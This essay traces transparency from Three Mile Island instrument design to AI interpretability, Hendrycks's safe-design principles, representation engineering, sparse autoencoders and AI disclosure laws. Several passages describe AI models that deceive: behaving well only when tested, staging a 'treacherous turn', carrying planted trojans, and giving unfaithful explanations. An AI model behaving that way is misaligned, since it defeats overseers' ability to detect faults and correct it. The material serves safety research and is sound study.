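# Transparency as a Safe-Design Principle and Its Application to AI Interpretability

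## Transparency in safety engineering and the Three Mile Island accident

In safety engineering, transparency is the principle that the people who run a hazardous system must understand it and see its current condition well enough to interact with it safely. It is a design principle like the more familiar one of redundancy, which means fitting a spare for a part that may fail. Transparency matters most where people control a process they cannot observe directly. For example, a reactor crew cannot see into the vessel at full power, so they rely on dials and lamps. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors have since listed transparency among the safe design principles for artificial intelligence.

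The principle has three requirements, and a system can meet one while failing the others. The instruments must show the system's true state, meaning the quantities that, together with its inputs, determine what it does next. The operator must have a correct model of how the system behaves. The information must also arrive in a form and at a speed that people can use before damage occurs. Leveson (2006) recommends much the same to designers in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, a set of MIT lecture slides. Feedback should test the assumptions behind a decision early enough to correct it, and operators should be able to interpret the monitors easily.

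### Observability

In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, the exact version of the demand about instruments is called observability. A system is observable if someone can work out its state from its measured outputs.

Take a tank with a drain valve. Call the water level h and the valve opening v, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). At each time step the level falls by a times v, where a is some positive number, and the valve stays where it is:

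h(next) = h − a·v

v(next) = v

If the only instrument is a level gauge, two readings are enough to calculate how far the valve is open. The first reading is h and the second is h − a·v, where v is the valve opening and a is how far the level falls between readings when the valve is fully open. The difference between the readings, divided by a, is v. For example, if a fully open valve drains 2 centimetres a minute and the gauge drops from 100 to 99 centimetres in one minute, the valve is half open.

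Engineers collect these dependencies in an observability matrix, with one row for each reading and one column for each unknown. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent rows. An operator can work out the whole state only if the rank equals the number of unknowns, which here is two.

| Instrument | Observability matrix (semicolon between rows) | Rank | What the operator can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
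| Gauge on the water level | [1 0; 1 −a] | 2 | Level and valve opening |
| Sensor on the valve | [0 1; 0 1] | 1 | Valve opening only |
| Light showing the command to the valve | [0 0; 0 0] | 0 | Neither |

The light scores zero because it would look the same regardless of the level or where the valve had stuck. Valves usually move as commanded, so on a normal day the command is decent evidence of the valve's position. But that inference assumes the valve worked, which is what the operator wanted to check.

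*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) gives the design rule that feedback should show that a valve opened, not merely that the command reached it. Leveson describes an explosion in a US Air Force system where a relief valve failed to open on command. Two lights on the control board indicated that it had opened, so the operator did not open the backup valve. Investigators found that the indicator circuit sensed only the signal at the valve. An extensive safety analysis had put a low probability on both valves failing together but had left out the possibility of a wiring mistake.

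### The operator's model and the operator's time

The level gauge trick works only for someone who knows that the level falls by a times v and that nothing else changes it. Leveson calls this knowledge a process model and holds that every controller, human or automatic, needs one. The model contains the relations between the variables, their current values and the ways the process can change. A thermostat needs little more than the present temperature and the target, whereas air traffic control needs a very large model. Accidents often follow when the model does not match the process. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, for example, ordered the ship out of its berth, mistakenly believing that its doors were closed.

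Psychologists study the same thing under the name situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant cues, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* describes her framework as the dominant one. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) names attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness, so an additional display can hinder the operator as well as help. Some researchers have defined transparency itself using Endsley's three levels. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* sets out one such scheme, in which an interface should help people perceive a machine's current state and plans, comprehend its reasoning, and project how likely it is to fail.

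Experiments on such interfaces have had mixed results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews 17 studies, nine of which measured situation awareness. Some of the nine found an improvement, including an experiment that gave nuclear control room operators explicit spoken and visual information about what the automation was doing. Others found no effect.

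Operators also need time to understand what a plant is doing, and automation can leave them with less of it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who only monitors the automatic controls lacks that feel when they fail, and has to take over with minimal information. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be corrected, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If a person must check a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them at a rate the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

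Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She gave a pressurized water reactor as an example of a process that can fail this quickly. Three Mile Island also had a pressurized water reactor, but its failure unfolded slowly, and the crew had more than two hours to respond.

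### The accident of 28 March 1979

Just after four in the morning, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was running at 97 percent power when the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators could not draw enough heat from the reactor, so the water circulating through the core grew hotter and expanded. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that regulates pressure in the cooling circuit. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and the chain reaction stopped. So far the plant had behaved as its designers intended. But the fuel still gave off about 6 percent of its earlier heat, which cooling water had to carry away.

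Within seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close. An electrical signal to close it was sent, but the valve stayed open. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980), a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the valve's indicator as a single red light that came on with the signal to open and went out with the signal to close. When the light went out, the crew took the valve to be shut. A military display standard that Malone and colleagues used as their benchmark ruled out using an unlit lamp to show that something is complete.

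Water and steam now poured out through the valve. After two minutes the pressure was so low that emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons a minute. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the official inquiry, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open if the crew had left the pumps running.

The crew cut them back because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. Their training had taught them to fear letting the pressurizer fill completely with water ("going solid"), because the pressure is hard to control without a cushion of steam. No instrument measured the water around the core. Malone and colleagues found that operators had learned to infer it from the pressurizer, assuming that water there meant the core was covered. So they took the rising level to mean that the system was full, and about four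 and a half minutes into the accident they reduced the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The level rose while the reactor was losing water through the open valve, at first because the pumps were adding more than the valve let out. About five and a half minutes in, the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam displaced water from the core into the pressurizer. In the tank model, this adds a third unknown, an inflow w, and the level now changes by w − a·v at each step. However many readings an operator takes, the gauge gives only the level and that difference, so the rank is still two while there are three unknowns. A rising level is compatible with a wide-open valve if water enters faster than the valve lets it out. A sensor that measured the valve's actual position would have supplied the third independent row.

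For more than two hours the crew misunderstood the plant's condition. The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were moving steam as well as water, and the crew, following their operating limits, shut them down, the last pair 101 minutes into the accident. The water level then fell below the top of the core. At about 6:20 somebody closed the block valve, a backup valve in the relief line, and the leak stopped. By then the damage was severe. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods. Nearly all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant.

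The control room had made matters worse. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. The President's Commission found that the firm that designed the room had recognized this danger but never dealt with it. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and jammed once. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later told the inquiry, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." People stop noticing warnings that are always on, and a shift supervisor testified that the panel had never shown fewer than 52 lit alarms, even on ordinary days.

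### Signs of the leak that the crew explained away

The badly wired lamp was only part of the problem, because other instruments did register the leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The tank that caught the discharge filled and burst its safety disc. An alarm reported high water in the sump of the reactor building, and pressure in the cooling circuit stayed low throughout.

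The crew noticed several of these signs and had an explanation for each. The relief valve had leaked slightly for weeks, so they were used to a hot pipe, and nobody had told them what temperature was too high. They attributed the water in the sump to a leaking steam generator, and a small drop in building pressure when they isolated that generator seemed to confirm this. They could not see the discharge tank gauges from the main operating positions, and no chart recorded the trend. The emergency procedure for a loss of coolant also did not match what they saw, because it described both pressure and level falling, and the level was high.

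Malone and colleagues report that the people who finally recognized the open valve were new to the problem. They compared the temperature below the relief valve with that below the neighbouring safety valves, 280°F against 220°F by one set of readings, and correctly concluded that the relief valve was open. The first crew had the same figures, and it was not a weak crew. Its shift supervisor had the highest score of all the plant's operators in the latest requalification examination. But operators spent only 5 percent of their training time on simulators, and the whole programme complied with the government's standards.

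A light showing the relief valve's actual position would probably have been enough that morning, since closing the block valve was simple, but it would not have made the plant transparent. The President's Commission noted that the procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the reactor would be losing coolant unless the crew closed the block valve. A hole elsewhere at the top of the pressurizer could also have produced the same rising level and falling pressure, and no light would have indicated it. The crew lacked a mental model in which the pressurizer could be full while the core was emptying.

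### Davis-Besse and the warnings that went nowhere

Several engineers had that model more than a year before the accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. Pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency injection. Luckily, the plant was at 9 percent power, and they shut the block valve after about 20 minutes.

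A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that if the same event happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would be uncovered, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official pointed out the same danger in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, independently analyzed the problem and sent the analysis to both the supplier and the regulator. According to the President's Commission, none of these warnings reached the plants before the accident. By then, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers.

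The President's Commission blamed the accident on poor training, confusing procedures, the control room, and the failure of organizations to learn from earlier incidents. It assigned responsibility to the utility, its suppliers and the regulator. Given these problems, it was convinced that such an accident was "eventually inevitable". Other investigators attributed the accident to operator error. The Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but did not accept them as the fundamental cause. It also thought that a few fairly inexpensive changes to the control room would have helped a good deal. For example, the control room had no direct indication that the coolant was turning to steam.

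However, cheap changes can backfire. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that enlarges the problem, to the remedies of human-factors engineering: training, procedures, design and automation. The red light is an example. The plant installed it only after the relief valve stuck open a year before the accident. Without the light, the crew would at least not have been falsely assured that the valve was shut.

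### Weights and activations

Every number inside a neural network can be read, so missing gauges are not the difficulty. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in a text or an image as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing anything negative with zero. Training sets the weights by adjusting them slightly over many examples, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed. The results that each layer computes for a particular input are called activations. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 computes 2·3 − 1·4, so its activation is 2.

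Anyone who has the model's files can read all of these numbers exactly, as if every quantity in the tank had a perfect sensor. But v stands for the opening of a valve because an engineer put a valve there, while nobody decided what the unit with an activation of 2 should stand for. Training produced that unit's weights because they improved the network's output. A large language model has billions of weights and computes new activations for every fragment of text, and nobody knows what most of these numbers mean.

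## How Hendrycks and his co-authors apply the principle to models and developers

Hendrycks and his co-authors have treated unreadable networks as a safety problem since at least 2021, but they did not at first call the remedy transparency. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the safety work needed in machine learning (ML) into four areas containing twelve problems. None is named transparency or interpretability. The closest is "hidden model functionality", which falls under monitoring, along with detecting anomalies and making a model's stated confidence reliable. Much of the monitoring work is meant to help operators watch a system, for instance by giving them anomaly detectors with few false alarms.

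An attacker can plant hidden functionality in a model by tampering with its training. A facial recognition system, for example, could be made to grant access to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery while behaving normally for everyone else. Hidden functionality can also arise unintentionally. OpenAI's GPT-3 language models became able to do arithmetic as they grew larger, though nobody had explicitly trained them to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest screening models for dangerous abilities with a large and changing set of tests. More ambitiously, they suggest predicting what a model can do from its weights alone, since ordinary prompts may not reveal all its abilities. Researchers could test such a method by planting a known flaw in a model and checking whether the method finds it.

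Hendrycks and his co-authors deliberately left out the word "interpretability". In a comment in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks explained that they had avoided a broad call for it and picked specific problems related to transparency that they considered more tractable and more neglected.

### A principle in one sentence and a rating in dots

A year later, transparency had become both a principle and a research problem. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing existential risks from AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list seven safe design principles and describe transparency in one sentence: "Transparency improves our ability to understand and reason about systems." This is looser than the engineering version because it doesn't mention an operator, present condition or safe interaction.

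Their appendix describes the research problem as clarifying the inner workings of AI models and making the models easier for people to understand. They hope transparency tools will expose deception and reveal unexpected capabilities. They worry in particular about a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until people can no longer correct it. With successful tools, they write, a person could predict how a model would behave in various situations "without testing it".

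This goal is harder to meet for a neural network than for the tank. Anyone who knows the tank's level, valve opening and drain rate can work out the next level on paper. Someone with a network's weights can also calculate its output for a given input, but that amounts to running the model, which is a test. To predict the output without testing, people need a description that is much shorter than the network and still holds for inputs nobody has tried.

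Hendrycks and Mazeika were not optimistic about reaching this goal soon. They rated each research problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability from one to three dots, as the 2021 paper had. The table gives the ratings for transparency and the problems most closely related to it.

| Problem | Paper | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden model functionality | 2021 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
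| Transparency | 2022 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Trojans (planted backdoors) | 2022 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In the 2021 key, three dots for importance mean that progress would directly reduce the risk of the more plausible permanent catastrophes. One dot for neglectedness means that the subject is among the ten most researched at leading conferences. One dot for tractability means that even a large effort would probably not be very fruitful yet, perhaps because researchers lack the right concepts. Transparency is the only one of the twelve problems in the 2022 table with a single dot for both neglectedness and tractability.

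The ratings are advice on where one more researcher would help most, and Hendrycks and Mazeika call them rough estimates that will change. Honest AI includes finding out what models hold to be true, "perhaps by analyzing their internal representations", so it too involves looking inside the network, yet it scores better on both counts. Apparently the authors had more hope of reading one useful quantity from a network than of understanding the network in general.

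### The autopilot

Hendrycks gives the fullest statement of the principle in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2025 textbook. His definition again includes the operator and safe interaction, and his example is an aircraft's autopilot. A pilot should know how the autopilot works, how to activate it and how to override it. Pilots who know this can take over when they need to and will not switch it on or off by accident.

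Hendrycks then applies a more demanding version of the principle to AI. He writes that research into AI transparency aims to design deep learning systems, which are built from many-layered neural networks, so that operators better understand the systems' "internal decision-making processes". This should help operators keep control and anticipate poor or deceptive decisions.

But pilots only have to know what the autopilot will do in each of its modes, which mode is on and how to disconnect it. They can learn this without reading its code or knowing the equations that govern the control surfaces. A review question in the AI Safety Book's *Safe Design Principles*, on the textbook's website, has a similarly undemanding example of transparency. A cabin crew can talk to the pilot from outside the cockpit and know a code that lets them in if the pilot stops answering. The crew don't need to understand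 how the lock or the pilot's brain works.

So the definition alone does not justify requiring that people understand a network's internals. A model might satisfy the definition if operators knew its limits and could reliably stop it, even if nobody could interpret any of its weights.

There is still a good case for asking more of AI. One reason is that a pilot's manual draws on the knowledge of the autopilot's designers. Nobody has equivalent knowledge of a large network, so its manual has to rely mostly on tests, and tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular string of ten lower-case letters. There are 26¹⁰ such strings, about 141 trillion, and a tester who tried a million every second would need roughly four and a half years to get through them.

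Deception makes this worse, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. Hendrycks and colleagues point to digital organisms that evolved to recognize when an experimenter was monitoring them and "play dead", and to Volkswagen cars that cut their emissions during inspections. Hendrycks writes in the textbook that competent deception is intrinsically hard to tell from genuine helpfulness. An honest model and a deceptive one can produce identical test results, just as two different states of the tank can produce identical readings. More tests of the same kind will never tell them apart, so the operator needs a different instrument.

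That is a strong argument for looking inside the network, but it supports only a demand for an instrument that detects deception, which is narrower than the textbook's demand. An operator with a dependable detector could know as little about the rest of the network as a pilot knows about the autopilot's code.

### What counts as an explanation

Hendrycks has other reasons for wanting transparency, some of which require more than a warning that something is wrong. People may have a right to an explanation when an opaque system influences a prison sentence. Courts may hesitate to hold developers liable for behaviour that the developers could not have predicted or understood, but a developer who could have found the fault with available tools has less of an excuse. Without such tools, the blame may fall on a human operator who had little control over the outcome. Hendrycks also suggests that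 governments could require AI systems to meet a minimum standard of understandability.

Such a standard would be hard to meet, since even methods much simpler than neural networks are difficult to interpret. Principal component analysis, a common statistical technique, can describe any photograph of a face as a mixture of basic images called eigenfaces. One eigenface may represent lighting and another facial hair, but most don't correspond to any feature a person would recognize. Single units in a network are often just as hard to interpret. Hendrycks shows the images that most strongly activate a randomly chosen unit. The unit seems to respond to text about travel or moving, though it is hard to be sure.

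Hendrycks names three virtues of an explanation. An explanation has *predictive power* if it helps people anticipate what the model will do in new situations, *faithfulness* if it accurately reflects the model's internal workings, and *simplicity* if people can understand it. Simplicity and faithfulness conflict, because a printout of every weight and activation would be perfectly faithful but useless. Hendrycks accepts that any usable explanation loses some information.

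The textbook applies these tests to four approaches, beginning with explanations in ordinary language. Researchers gave a language model multiple-choice questions on which option (a) was always correct, and the model learned to answer (a) every time. On new questions where (a) was wrong, it still chose (a) and gave a plausible but false argument for it, without mentioning the pattern that had determined its answer. The explanation was simple but unfaithful. It also had no predictive power, because a reader who believed it would expect the model to pick (b) when the facts favoured (b). People also give unfaithful explanations. For example, mock jurors tend to be more lenient with attractive defendants, but they almost never cite attractiveness as a reason.

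Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's output, do worse. Many of them look much the same when researchers generate them from an untrained network with random weights, so they cannot show what a network has learned. Like the red light at Three Mile Island, which did not show whether the valve had actually closed, these maps are more misleading because they are easy to read.

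The two remaining approaches work directly on the network's internals. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer a network starting from its small parts, while in representation engineering they look for activation patterns that stand for concepts such as honesty. Hendrycks prefers representation engineering, and argued more sharply against the mechanistic approach in 2025.

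Predictive power is the easiest of the three virtues to check. An experimenter can show people an explanation, ask them to forecast the model's answers to new inputs and count how often the forecasts are right. Faithfulness is harder to measure because measuring it requires independent knowledge of what the network is doing, which the explanation was supposed to supply. Researchers can get that knowledge for one flaw at a time by planting the flaw themselves, as the 2021 paper proposed.

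### Openness inside an AI developer

After Davis-Besse, nobody passed on to the plants the warnings of the engineers who understood the danger, and better instruments would not have solved that problem. The three texts also cover this kind of failure, but mostly under other names.

Hendrycks and Mazeika include transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers, audits and documentation in a long list of "indirect or diffuse contributing factors" that affect safety without fixing any particular fault. They therefore treat openness within a developer as a systemic factor. Transparency is the only one of these factors that is also among the seven design principles.

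The textbook leaves slightly more room for applying transparency to developers. Introducing the design principles, Hendrycks notes that they also apply to the system around an AI, including "the operations of the organization" that creates it. The passage on transparency, however, discusses only operators and the systems they operate. The chapter on catastrophic risks treats open communication as a trait of a strong safety culture, in which people can raise problems "without fear of retribution". High reliability organizations, such as well-run aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, encourage their members to report every mistake and anomaly. The same chapter lists transparency as one of several layers of defence, but the word again refers to the inner workings of AI systems.

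The governance chapter covers transparency under the term "assurance", meaning the ways people inside and outside a company find out whether its controls are adequate. Internally, this requires clear reporting lines and perhaps an audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Externally, companies can publish documentation on each model, describe their safety plans, hire outsiders to audit or attack their systems, and pay people who find flaws.

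In these passages Hendrycks never calls organizational openness a design principle, but the extension would be natural. Having auditors report to the board and not to the executives they audit is as much a design decision as where to run the wire from a valve. Hendrycks also uses a fictional story to show what happens without such a channel. A company's chief risk officer warns that the next model could help hackers. The other executives overrule the warning, and after a second dispute the officer resigns under an agreement not to criticize the company. The public never learns that anyone objected, and terrorists later use a more capable model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

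### What developers now have to disclose

Three American states have written some of these measures into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes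 it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

These duties cover incident reports, whistleblowers, documentation and, in Illinois, audits, and they correspond closely to the factors that Hendrycks and Mazeika listed in 2022. They do not set the minimum standard of understandability that Hendrycks suggested. A developer can comply with SB 53 by describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, even if none of its staff can explain how its model arrives at an answer.

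Beyond what the law requires, disclosure is patchy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the models' effects. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average may have fallen partly because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies. A high score also doesn't mean that a company understands its models. IBM can document its training data thoroughly and still be unable to interpret its networks' activations.

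### Objections to disclosure

Some information is dangerous to publish. Hendrycks recalls that open research on the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s prompted a German weapons programme, and that the Manhattan Project then worked in secret. Powerful AI could likewise serve both good and harmful ends, and it is hard to tell in advance which findings will be dangerous. This is a serious objection to releasing weights or detailed training methods, but a much weaker one to incident reports and audits, because a developer can give a regulator or an auditor details that it withholds from the public. Hendrycks describes a similar compromise for models, "structured access", in which people can use a model through a controlled interface but cannot copy or modify it.

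SB 53 allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided that they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full versions. This is reasonable, but it lets a company that may have something to hide make the first decision about what to redact. An independent auditor who sees the full versions can catch improper redactions, so the Illinois audit requirement is important.

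The complaint that disclosure produces paperwork without insight is harder to answer. Hendrycks warns of developers for whom safety is "merely a matter of box-ticking", and of "safetywashing", where companies exaggerate their commitment to safety or the effectiveness of their methods. Operator training at Three Mile Island met government standards but left the crew unprepared. Outside scrutiny can also fail. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Boeing, which took shortcuts on safety and pressured inspectors before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

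This complaint applies least to incident reports, because they concern particular events that other people can investigate. The operators at Three Mile Island would have learned more from a list of the nine earlier stuck valves than from any statement of safety policy. But someone has to send the list to the people who need it. SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to produce a yearly anonymized, aggregated report on the incidents it reviews, starting in 2027. Anonymizing and aggregating the incidents protects the companies that report them, but may remove the details another developer would need to recognize the same fault in its own model.

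## Two ways to understand a trained network: high-level patterns or small parts

Researchers disagree about whether to study a network top-down, as in representation engineering, or bottom-up, as in mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks helped develop the top-down approach and argued in 2025 that the field should put fewer resources into the bottom-up one.

### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the top-down approach and gave it a basic method. They drew on neuroscience, where one school explains thinking by the connections between individual neurons and another by patterns of activity across large populations of them. They thought the second school had explained complex thought better, and they expected the same to be true for artificial networks.

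To find a pattern for honesty, the researchers give the model the same statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and record the activations in a given layer. Subtracting one recording from the other cancels most of what they share and leaves the effect of the instruction. The researchers then apply principal component analysis, the technique behind the eigenfaces, to many such differences and keep the direction along which the differences vary most. They first reverse the sign of every second difference, because the technique discards the average, which would otherwise contain the effect they are looking for. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

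The direction is a list of numbers, v, with one entry for each unit in the layer. Let R be the list of activations for a new input. The honesty reading is R·v: multiply each activation by the matching entry of v and add up the results. To control the model, the researchers change R before the next layer receives it:

R(new) = R + c·v, to strengthen honesty (or R − c·v, to weaken it)

R(new) = R − (R·v / v·v)·v, to remove the pattern altogether

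Here c sets the strength. Suppose a layer has only two units, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (2, 1). The reading is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Adding v once gives (2.6, 1.8) and raises the reading to 3. Removing the pattern gives (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the reading to zero.

On held-out examples, the reading showed with over 90 percent accuracy whether the model had been told to be honest. Zou and colleagues also tried it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under standard scoring, the largest Llama 2 chat model chose the right answer 29.9 percent of the time. When they picked whichever answer scored highest on a truthfulness direction, accuracy rose to between 65.9 and 69.8 percent, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Using control, they raised a smaller model's accuracy from 35.9 to 42.4 percent by adding a fixed honesty vector, and to 54 percent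 by computing a new vector for each question, which took more than three times as much computation.

These results are from 2023 models, and the paper gives good reasons for caution about what the readings mean. The lie detector also responded when a model merely discussed lying, for instance at the words "too high that it would raise suspicion". A similar indicator for immorality responded to "use the gun" in a harmless passage. A pattern that predicts well may also have little effect on what the model does. In an experiment on how desirable a scenario is, the direction that classified scenarios most accurately barely changed the model's output when the researchers strengthened or suppressed it. They therefore recommend intervening on a pattern as well as reading it.

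### Hendrycks and Hiscott's critique

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the bottom-up approach is a poor fit for neural networks because they are complex systems. They think researchers should study networks at a higher level, where simpler regularities hold, as scientists do with other complex systems. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

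A second argument, from Hendrycks and Hiscott, is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave things out. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a compression of a billion to one. If so short an explanation captured everything the model did, nobody would have needed such a large model. The explanation will omit the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

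They also point to the field's record. Pictures of what excites a single unit looked promising in 2015, but many units respond to several unrelated things. In 2021, researchers found sentences that seemed to reveal the role of a unit in the language model BERT, and the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months in 2023 finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the question changed slightly. (Hendrycks and Hiscott count saliency maps as a failure as well, though those were never an attempt to reverse-engineer anything.)

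Their most recent example is that Google DeepMind researchers were deprioritizing sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into simpler components. That is the claim on the website of AI Frontiers, which published the article, and it is correct. In the newsletter edition they write, too broadly, that Google DeepMind was deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability. The researchers, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, wrote that they were setting aside fundamental work on sparse autoencoders "for the moment". They planned to turn to other studies of models' internals, including those of models deliberately made deceptive.

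The argument from size is weaker than it looks because it only rules out a short explanation of everything a model does. An explanation of one behaviour can still be short. For example, investigators explained the accident at Three Mile Island without describing every pipe in the plant. The argument also counts against representation engineering, which reduces thousands of activations to a single honesty score and can miss rare cases just as easily.

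Hendrycks and Hiscott's other argument for the top-down view is that models largely keep their behaviour when researchers delete whole layers. Zou and colleagues had already called such findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. But a part can have an identifiable function even if the system runs without it, like a pump in a plant that has a spare.

The underlying disagreement is about whether networks contain steps that a person could follow. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it an assumption that they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Philosophy is unlikely to settle the question, and experiments have so far raised problems for both views.

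### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Studying a network from its small parts up naturally starts with single units, and this sometimes worked in image models. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability research. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he recalls that researchers found a unit that detected cars by responding to wheels beneath a car's body. When his colleagues turned to language models, they found that most units responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

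They explain this by superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction instead of its own unit. For example, two units can hold three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart. The network can distinguish the concepts as long as they seldom occur together. But at least one of the units will respond to all three, which makes that unit confusing to study alone.

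A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions. It is a small separate network that turns the activations x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ·(number of non-zero entries in z)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets how heavily the training penalizes each extra entry. Each entry of z is called a feature. To name it, a person or another AI model reads the passages that activate it most and guesses what they share. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating. When the company amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

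Features that act on one another form a circuit. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with a feature for "capital" produces the answer, Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this circuit on a case nobody had used to find it. They replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento, as one would predict from the circuit. However, they report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

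Amodei argues for the bottom-up approach because a deceptive model may lie when asked whether it is deceptive. He wants the equivalent of a brain scan for models, which could reveal lying, power-seeking and other faults that nobody had thought to test for. He bet that such a scan would be reliable within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He concedes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, that researchers had found only a few of what may be millions of circuits, and that AI might become extremely powerful before the scan was ready.

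*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. They also acknowledge that sparse autoencoders rebuild activations imperfectly and that the idea of a feature still lacks firm foundations. In a later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew in advance which features the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the features.

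### Detecting harmful requests

An imperfect tool might still be useful. In practice, the better approach is the one that better predicts or changes what a model does in cases the researchers have not seen. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders this way by trying to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

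They compared linear probes with detectors that used only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a weight for every activation from labelled examples. The team expected the sparse autoencoder detectors to transfer better to new prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

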